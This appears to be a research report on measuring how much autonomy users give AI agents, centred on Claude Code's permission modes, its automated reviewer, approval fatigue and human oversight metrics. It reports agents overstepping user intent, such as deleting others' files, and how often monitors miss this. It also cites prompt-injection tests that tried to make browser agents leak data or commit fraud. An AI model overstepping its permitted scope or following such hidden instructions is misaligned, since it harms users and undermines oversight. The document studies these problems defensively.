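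Each rating depends on particular lines of code, such as the one that sets `human_input_mode` in AutoGen. With "always", the agent asks a person for input after every step. With "terminate", it asks only about when to stop, and with "never" it doesn't ask at all.

Three researchers scored ten applications. They gave seven the highest autonomy rating for human involvement and eight the highest for actions, usually because the agent could run any code it wrote. The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, since developers can add custom tools that are hard to assess from the code. Ten applications are too few to estimate the autonomy of agents in general, but the method is cheap, doesn't require running a possibly dangerous agent, and could be repeated on thousands of public projects. Most of the developers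 kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, so a change in a popular framework's defaults could change the autonomy of many agents at once.

Code can still give a misleading picture of human involvement. An application may have one agent that talks to a person while several others work without human input. Even under "always", an agent may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. The researchers also couldn't say whether an agent that asks after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several search tools, because the answer depends on which actions need approval.

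### Designed and exercised autonomy

Levels mostly describe *designed autonomy*, which is what a system's design, settings and instructions allow it to do without a person. *Exercised autonomy* is what the system actually does without one. SAE International says its levels concern only the design. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver, and someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still the person who must take over. A person can also do more than the level requires. For example, a Level 4 test car remains at Level 4 while a safety driver supervises it and intervenes. The standard describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured", and no set of tests can conclusively establish one.

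With agents, the gap can be large even when everyone follows the instructions. Suppose two programmers use the same coding agent at the same level, and it asks before opening a new website. One is updating software that depends on 30 outside services and answers 30 requests in a day, while the other is tidying up old code and answers none. In a discussion of research on levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a critic that existing models may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. Users can also misunderstand the role a designer gave them. The compendium cites a study in which some people didn't realise when they had to take over from an agent.

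Averaging levels adds another problem, because the steps between them have no fixed size. Suppose two firms have ten agents each. The first firm's agents are all at L3, while the second has five at L1 and five at L4. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first firm seems to delegate more. But the numbers only put the levels in order, and numbering them 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 would preserve that order. The averages would then be 3 and 3.5, and the second firm would seem to delegate more. Feng and colleagues themselves suggest that the last step can be small, since an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to start earning money may pose similar risks to an L5 agent that needs none. SAE International rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. Reporting the share of agents, or of sessions, at each level avoids this problem.

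Some scales also measure capability instead of authority. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* reviews an older scale that ranks systems by the length of task they can complete, from a few minutes to a month, regardless of what they are permitted to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels describe what a system "can" do. If "can" refers to ability, changing a permission setting would never change a system's level, and Codex would stay at one level throughout the example above.

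The test that Feng and colleagues propose has a similar problem. The tester first runs an agent without help and rates it L5 if it passes enough tasks. If it doesn't, the tester adds more human involvement each round until it does. Suppose a bank's agent passes the first round, but the bank requires it to ask before every payment. The test would put it at L5, although by their definition it is at L4 or below. An incompetent agent that nobody supervises could be rated L2. A trend in such scores would mainly show that models were improving.

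### What levels are for

Defenders of levels can reply that most of these scales were meant for assigning duties, not tracking trends, and that designed autonomy is the right thing to describe for that purpose. A driver needs to know before setting off whether the car might prompt them to take over, and a law about sleeping at the wheel has to treat Levels 3 and 4 differently. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation made manufacturers responsible for determining their vehicles' levels under SAE's definitions, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The road-safety regulator would review each designation and tell the manufacturer if it disagreed.

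In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about the standard, the interviewee describes it as an engineering document that isn't really aimed at the general public. However, the standard's principles include being useful to the media and in public discourse, so it is not surprising that people use the levels more loosely.

Feng and colleagues propose using their levels for *autonomy certificates*. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and evidence that it stays at or below a certain level. The body would test that claim and issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Changing any of these could require renewing the certificate, though a minor update might get a quicker review.

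Such a certificate could help a hospital or bank decide which agents to allow, but it would have to cover the permission menu. An agent certified at L4 couldn't keep a setting that lets users raise it to L5. A certificate also sets only a maximum, so counting certificates would measure how much autonomy agents are allowed to have, even if users run most of them well below that level.

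## How often do users let agents act without asking?

An autonomy level sets the maximum autonomy an agent can have, and users choose how much of it to allow. The most detailed public figures on that choice come from Claude Code. By June 2026, about half of its command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with nearly all checks off. In August, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default, so figures from later months are a weaker guide to users' own preferences.

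### The permission modes of a coding agent

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of Claude Code's documentation, describes six modes as of November 2026:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read project files and run commands that change nothing | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder | Claude Code asks the user |
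| Plan | Research and write a plan | Edits wait until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Read and edit project files, and do whatever the automated reviewer approves | The reviewer blocks them |
| Don't ask | Only what Manual mode or a rule already allows | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Claude Code asks about or refuses a few extreme actions |

When an agent in Manual mode is about to run a short Python program it has just written, Claude Code shows the programmer the command and waits. The programmer can allow it once, tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands of that kind, or use a single keystroke to approve it and switch the whole session to auto mode.

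The programmer can also write rules in a settings file. An allow rule lets the agent run matching commands without asking, an ask rule makes it ask first, and a deny rule blocks them in every mode, even with the other checks off. An allow rule can cover a single test command or, as with Codex, every command beginning with "python", which is close to unlimited permission.

In auto mode, an action goes through these steps:

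1. Claude Code applies the user's rules, but sets aside allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude gets a reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

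Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) introduced this design in March. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. Unlike OpenAI's Auto-review, it doesn't see the main agent's messages or the results of its tool calls, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic found that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because the second sample was so small, the true rate of missed actions could be about ten percentage points higher or lower.

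In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared code's history. Anthropic called auto mode a clear improvement for people who had been running the agent without checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved each action.

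Bypass mode has no reviewer. Claude Code warns users the first time they use it and asks them to accept responsibility, and Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments. A few checks remain, such as asking the user before the agent deletes their whole home folder.

The delegation share is 100% in "don't ask" mode, where the agent can do only what somebody allowed beforehand, and close to 100% in bypass mode, where it can do nearly anything the user's computer allows. As with sandboxes, the share means little without a description of the limits on the agent.

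### How behaviour changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that more experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without asking more often. Among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions ran roughly 20% of their interactive sessions on full auto-approve, approving no actions by hand. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic had not yet introduced auto mode, so these users weren't relying on that mode's reviewer.

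More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, but as they gain experience they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It found a similar pattern in the agents its customers build. Around 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, but only 67% did on complex tasks, where approving every step is less practical. Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

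This is plausible, but other explanations fit the same figures. For example, people who reach high session counts may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Only five months passed between the sign-up cutoff and the study's publication, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was a heavy user, averaging about five a day. Tracking the same people from their first session to their 750th would separate this difference between users from growing trust.

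Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate per turn, even if users paid no more attention. If a user had a 1% chance of interrupting after each action, they would interrupt 4.9% of five-action turns and 9.6% of ten-action turns.

Every new user began with manual approval by default, so part of the rise in auto-approve may come from people who always wanted it and eventually found the setting.

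Interruptions also aren't always a form of oversight. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Both trends are averages over all sessions at a given level of experience, so they don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt, which the monitoring explanation requires. Interruption rates per action for each permission mode would test that explanation better.

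### What users had put in their settings

Settings files give more direct evidence of standing permissions. When Anthropic announced its new default in August 2026, it published these figures, which it dates to June for the allow rules:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.
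- 62% of users had at some time used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

Many of the allow rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which it considers nearly equivalent. It doesn't say whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are percentages of all users, 48% had a broad rule, which is nearly everyone who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of rule-writers, about 24% of all users had a broad rule.

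It is easy to read too much into the 62% figure. Someone who clicked "don't ask again" once, for a harmless command, counts the same as someone who bypasses every check, and nobody can leave the group. The 25% figure is a better guide to everyday use, though it is a share of sessions, so heavy users have more influence on it. It also omits people who start in Manual mode but see few questions because they have a broad allow rule.

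The 25% is not comparable with February's 40%, so the difference does not show that delegation fell. The February figure covered only very experienced users and counted sessions without any manual approval, regardless of which setting produced them.

### The change of default

Anthropic then changed what happens when a user chooses nothing:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Anthropic publishes its account of auto mode, which users have to switch on |
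| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| 28 September | The default extends to Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, including Enterprise |
| 22 October | Anthropic announces the same default for most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week |

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that the first change had taken effect. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code lists the September change. For the other Claude apps, Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default. Anthropic justified the first change by saying that users already approved 97% of requests and that, in an experiment, the reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

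People who had already set another default could keep it, although Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation. Runs that a script launches with no person present also start in Manual mode unless somebody sets another mode. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval and doesn't have it.

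The new default means that auto-approve rates from before and after 14 August are not comparable, because a session can now be on auto-approve without anyone having changed a setting. Suppose that out of 100 users, 30 had chosen auto-approve, 10 had deliberately set Manual mode as their default, and 60 had never opened the settings. The day after the change, 90 would be on some form of auto-approve, although none of them had made a new decision. Vonk (2026), who had chosen auto mode in June, makes this point in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, writing that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

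February's experience curve would also look different if Anthropic measured it again. Most new users would now begin on auto-approve, so the curve would start high, and it could slope downwards if experienced users were more likely to switch back to Manual mode. The share of users who return to Manual mode and the share of sessions in bypass mode are now more informative, because both still require users to make a choice.

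The staggered rollout offers another way to measure the effect. Between 14 August and 28 September, Team plans had the new default and Enterprise plans generally didn't. If the rate of destructive mistakes had changed only on Team plans, the default would be a likely cause. Some Enterprise administrators had already switched auto mode on for their staff, so a fair comparison would have to exclude their plans.

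### Who decides to delegate

The change also moved much of the decision to delegate from the user to Anthropic. A user can still press two keys to return to Manual mode, but anyone who does nothing accepts Anthropic's choice. Employers can also choose for their staff. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a health-care company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

Auto mode didn't increase the agent's authority for everyone. A programmer who used to read every command lost a human check, so the delegation share rises under the strict definition. The share hardly changes for a programmer who had allowed all Python commands, although that agent is now under tighter control. Auto mode sets such rules aside and adds an automated check. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely,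 and the automated reviewer has since blocked something in about 10% of sessions.

Anthropic also decides what auto mode permits, and that has changed. Anthropic said in March that the reviewer's default rules blocked the agent from uploading changes directly to a project's main branch, the version of the code that everyone shares. By November the documentation listed uploads to any branch of the current project, including the main one, as allowed by default, although a project's own protections still apply. Somebody who used auto mode throughout gave the agent this extra authority without changing a setting. Other updates reduced the agent's authority, for example by blocking requests for a cloud server's own credentials. The number of sessions in auto mode therefore doesn't measure a fixed amount of delegation.

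Small changes to defaults can matter as much as the named modes. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a release of 1 July 2026 that allowed the agent to carry on if a person didn't answer its question within 60 seconds. This resembled level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. On 3 July Anthropic changed the default so that the agent waits for an answer, and left the timer as an option. In September it added a two-minute limit for the most dangerous deletions, after which Claude Code refuses the command if nobody has answered. Both timers let an unattended agent keep working, but the first did so by treating silence as consent.

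Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its own servers, so it can quickly withdraw authority from a great many agents if the reviewer proves unsafe. This central control also means that a mistake by Anthropic could affect all of those agents' users at once.

### Agents that use browsers and desktops

An agent that controls a browser or a whole desktop can buy things, send messages and log in to accounts. For these products, the kinds of action the agent still asks the user about matter more than how many times it asks.

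When Claude Code works through Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, the extension normally runs its own permission check for each website. On 17 September 2026 Anthropic changed auto mode so that actions the reviewer has approved skip this check. The reviewer's default rules then do much of the work, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code treats the main risky actions differently:

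- **Messages:** The reviewer doesn't block all messages to other people. It blocks one that contains sensitive details unless the user authorised those details for that recipient.
- **Logins:** The agent may use a password or key stored in the project's settings with the service it belongs to. The reviewer blocks browser actions that could send credentials, cookies or page content to another site.
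- **Purchases:** The documented list of blocked actions has no rule about purchases. The reviewer would have to recognise an unwanted one as going beyond the user's request.

An organisation can still require the user's approval for a tool that connects Claude to an outside service, and a developer can mark a tool as needing the user's interaction. In auto mode, neither the reviewer nor an allow rule can then answer for the user. For example, a shop could mark its checkout tool this way so that the buyer always confirms the order.

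Desktop control uses a coarser unit of permission, the app. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic began offering Team and Enterprise customers a beta of computer use, which lets Claude see the screen and work in desktop programs. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude can work in the apps that the user allows. Allowing an app gives Claude broad standing permission, since it doesn't by itself distinguish reading an email from sending one.

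Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, while using a browser, resist hidden instructions to leak data, commit financial fraud or give away passwords. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review on and 19.03% with full access.

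The reviewer accounts for little of Claude's result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even in bypass mode. Auto-review seems to have mattered more for Codex, where attacks succeeded about 70% less often than with full access. The test used the same browser connection for both products and left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

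## Does a human approval still amount to a human decision?

The strict delegation share counts every human approval as a human decision. This overstates people's authority if they approve requests without reading or understanding them. When Anthropic announced Claude Code's new default in August 2026, it reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Anthropic interpreted this gap as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

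A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that a reviewer is careless, because most requests may be harmless. If 3% of an agent's requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, and so does someone who denies 3% at random. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, an observer has to know how many of the bad requests each stopped.

The figure for plans shows that the same people don't accept everything. But a plan is usually written in ordinary language and presented before the work starts, and rejecting it may just be a way to ask for a different approach. A programmer who rewrites the plan and then approves 40 commands with little scrutiny has made many decisions about the work, but few of them concern its risks.

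### Approval fatigue and unreadable prompts

*Approval fatigue* sets in when people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. Habit or a deadline may therefore explain a long run of approvals, and could also explain why some experienced Claude Code users turned on auto-approve.

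Some prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on auto-approve. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

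### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence that people miss dangerous requests is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

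The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts are enough to fill in the full comparison:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943, so adding a tired human approver would have made almost no difference.

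Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, since testers were already missing 83% near the start. They may have found the commands hard to read or not cared.

The testers probably cared less than most users would, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose if a database in a test environment was deleted. On the other hand, people at work have deadlines and have already seen months of harmless prompts, which may make them less careful. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes empirical research on oversight for consisting largely of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks, and this experiment is another such study.

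Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and the experiment compared its reviewer with the permission prompt the company wanted to replace. It didn't test any design meant to restore attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists many such designs. An agent could present a finished batch of changes for review instead of asking about each one, or ask the user at a risky moment what assumption the approval rests on. Employers could enforce breaks and rotate reviewers. The experiment shows that people do badly with ordinary prompts, but it doesn't show that they can't do the job.

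### How the reviewer does on other tests

The reviewer's 89% also depends on the kind of mistake. Any reader can tell that some commands are dangerous, but others are harmful only because of something the user knows and hasn't written down.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the second kind on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but doesn't mention that only the user's own files may be deleted. The agent proposes deleting somebody else's files, and the automated reviewer approves. Across such tasks, the reviewers approved between 54% (Claude Code) and 93% (Codex) of actions that went beyond the permitted scope. Claude Code's reviewer also blocked 37% of permitted actions. The researchers found no statistically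 significant evidence that any of the three reviewers could tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.

For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% of those actions. When the agents then redid the tasks with the rules added, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs, so a sentence from the user about whose files may be deleted prevented more forbidden actions than the automated check did.

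Yang and colleagues didn't test people on the same requests. A user who knows who owns each file might easily outperform the reviewer, or might approve the deletion without looking at the file names. Until someone runs that comparison, Anthropic's experiment supports a claim only about visibly dangerous commands.

### The regraded sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

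These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in all sessions. Suppose Anthropic's systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions ran longer. Serious harm would then occur in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and about 7 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, which would reverse the result. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode.

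Users also chose their own mode at that time, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or better backups. Some of the harm in manual sessions could have come from commands that a broad allow rule let through without a prompt, and that harm would not reflect how well people review. The regrading is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment, although it does cover real work.

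### Automation bias

Independent research supports Anthropic's general finding. *Automation bias*, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Mitchell and colleagues trace the wider problem to Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 identified the "irony of automation" that the more a system does, the less practice and awareness its operators have when they need to step in.

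Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

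One popular remedy is to have people commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this on 48 physicians and final-year medical students. The participants classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90% to zero, and their own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. In the last stage, those who judged first were less accurate (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer first (65%). The judge-first group's unaided judgements hadn't deteriorated, so they were abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's. Only 12.5% of all participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

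When the AI was always wrong, the participants overruled it in more than half the cases, so their involvement had some value. But when the AI was 90% accurate, they lowered accuracy to 81%. Schlicker and colleagues point out that oversight can aim either to do better than the AI alone or to do no worse than a person alone. Their participants missed the first aim at the start and the second later on.

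People seem to rely on visible signs of failure when they review a coding agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily caught defects when a check visibly failed, but often missed those that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. The researchers therefore distinguish between how vigilant people feel, how much checking they do, and whether they find the error. Surveying users about whether they review an agent's work measures only how vigilant they feel.

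Field evidence is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the study did not measure the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, good reviewers would also approve more of it and comment less.

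### When people do better

People stopped far more unwanted actions in an experiment with plainer prompts, which described each action in ordinary words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling.

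People who were asked to approve each of 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven unwanted ones. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had passed on to them, including all seven unwanted ones, and blocked 53.9% of the unwanted ones. Nearly halving the number of prompts therefore didn't make people more careful, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. A third group wrote rules in advance and mostly chose "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when asked.

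Yan's 59.6% and Anthropic's 13.6% aren't directly comparable, because buying $12 travel insurance is easier to understand than a shell command and much less harmful than a bad one. Some of the approvals were also real decisions. Of those who approved every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many probably thought it was a good idea. Still, a person approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in the third group, and a delegation share would record all 133 as human decisions.

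### Effective oversight as coverage times detection

*Effective oversight* is human involvement that would change the outcome if the agent were wrong. Its two parts are *coverage*, the share of harmful actions that reach a person before they take effect, and *detection*, the share of those that the person stops. Multiplying them gives the share of all harmful actions that people prevent.

Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 visibly dangerous actions in a year. The detection rates below come from Anthropic's experiment, and the coverage rates are invented:

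| Who checks | Coverage | Detection | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 80% | 13.6% | 109 |
| A person who has already answered 50 prompts | 80% | 5% | 40 |
| A person whose broad allow rule removes most prompts | 30% | 13.6% | 41 |
| The automated reviewer | 80% | 89% | 712 |

The company's records would show a human approval for 691 of the dangerous actions in the first row. In the last row, the reviewer stops far more dangerous actions, but humans oversee almost no individual actions.

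Higher coverage can also lower detection, because each extra prompt uses up attention. In a hypothetical session with 100 prompts, a person catches 17% of the dangerous requests in the first 50 and 5% of those in the rest. If the dangerous requests are spread evenly, the person stops 11% of them. If the agent asks only about the riskiest 50 actions, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, the person stops about 15%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports a similar result for a system that decides when a coding agent should ask for approval, with safety highest when the agent asks about only some of its actions.

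Choosing what to ask people about is therefore a large part of oversight, and AI increasingly does it. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which proposes measures for AI companies' own research work, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. If the companies chose that fraction at random, even perfect reviewers would miss almost every problem. The value of human review depends on how well AI monitors choose which actions people see.

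### How to test whether approvals are real

In a September 2026 draft, Hsu and colleagues propose an *Agent Reliability Profile* for financial firms that includes such a test. A profile lists what an agent may do, where, with what controls and at which of five autonomy tiers, along with the supporting evidence. At tier T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4, it works within fixed limits without approvals.

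A firm can't claim T2 just because its software requires approval. Its approval logs must also show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If a loan officer approves every step of an application within seconds and never changes anything, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, whatever its settings. An outside assessor can run the tests, but needs the firm's approval logs to judge how reviewers behave.

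The main kinds of evidence they ask for differ in how easily they mislead:

| Evidence | What suggests real review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval latency | Harder proposals take longer | The time may include waiting in a queue |
| Edit rate | Reviewers correct proposals | Edits may be cosmetic |
| Rejection rate | It is in line with the agent's known error rate | A reviewer could reject the wrong proposals |
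| Seeded errors | Reviewers catch wrong proposals that the firm planted | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

Latency can be a misleading measure of how much review takes place. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while reviewers wrote fewer comments, so the extra hours were probably spent in a queue. A rejection rate also needs a baseline, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests using the machine's measured error rate, since someone who never overrules a machine that is known to make mistakes isn't reviewing it.

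A firm could measure directly how often reviewers catch errors by planting harmless but materially wrong proposals among the real ones and intercepting any that a reviewer approved. Anthropic's experiment was a one-off test of this kind. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past cases. Reviewers first judge the cases with plenty of time, and the firm then compares those judgements with what people catch under a normal workload.

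Small tests give imprecise results. If a bank plants 20 errors in a month and its reviewers catch 3, the detection rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. Planting many more errors would narrow the interval, but it could also make reviewers unusually alert, and the test would then overstate their normal performance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start to adjust their work to score well on the measure.

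### More delegation or better supervision?

If an automated reviewer catches more than a person does, has the user delegated further or supervised the agent better?

One view is that authority has clearly moved from the person to an AI system. The person used to be able to refuse each request, even if they seldom did, and now the system approves or refuses each one. The system can't be held liable, and it has no information about limits the user never wrote down. On this view, authority is still being delegated, even if better detection is a reason to accept that.

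The other answer is that the person had little authority to lose. Someone who approves 86% of clearly dangerous commands isn't deciding about them in any useful sense, and replacing those approvals with a check that works puts the agent under tighter control. People still choose the task, revise the plan and set the reviewer's rules. Hsu and colleagues similarly say that a well-built system in their T4 tier that fails safely may be less risky than a T3 system that relies on an inattentive person.

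The first answer is right about who decides, and the second may be right about how often the decision is good. A firm could report both by publishing its delegation share alongside the percentage of deliberately planted errors that its review catches. The evidence favors the automated reviewer by a wide margin on visibly dangerous commands. Nobody has shown whether a person or an automated reviewer does better on actions that are wrong only because of something the user knows. The case for counting a person's approval as a real decision is strongest for these actions.

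Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice depends on people reviewing carefully even when they are rarely asked to. Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether they do, because its testers answered ordinary prompts throughout the session.

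## How long do agents work unattended?

An agent that doesn't have to ask for approval can keep working while its user does something else. In Claude Code, the typical turn lasts about a minute or less, but roughly one in a thousand lasts most of an hour or longer. The heaviest users of coding agents run several at once, and each user's agents together work more than 24 hours a day.

### Ways to measure run length

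Suppose a programmer gives one agent a task at 9:00 and a second agent another task at 9:10. The first works for 40 minutes and performs 60 actions, and the second works for 20 minutes and performs 30. Run length could then mean any of the following:

- **Time per turn:** 40 minutes for one agent and 20 for the other.
- **Actions per turn:** 60 and 30.
- **Agent hours per user per day:** one hour, the sum of the two turns.
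- **Concurrency, the number of agents running at once:** a peak of two, and an average of 1.5 over the time when at least one was working.

None of these measures distinguishes a programmer who watches every step from one who goes to lunch. Run length therefore shows how long people leave an agent uninterrupted, which can be longer than the time they leave it unattended.

### Turn length in Claude Code

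In its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions. The median was about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes.

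The growth therefore comes from a very small share of use. According to *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of Claude Code and Codex logs, sessions average just over nine user requests, and the agent makes about 11 tool calls per request. At that many requests per session, a one-in-a-thousand turn would occur about once in 110 sessions.

An extreme percentile like the 99.9th is also sensitive to who is using the product. Anthropic's user base doubled between January and mid-February. If new users had made as many requests as existing users but never started a long run, turns long enough to be one in 1,000 before would have become one in 2,000, and the 99.9th percentile would have fallen without any user changing their behaviour. Anthropic offers this as one explanation for the dip. Another is that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

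Two independent datasets cover later months:

| Source | Claude Code turns covered | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive use, late 2025 to early 2026 | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| SWE-chat | Open-source developers who chose to publish their logs, January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Companies that share data with Jellyfish, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

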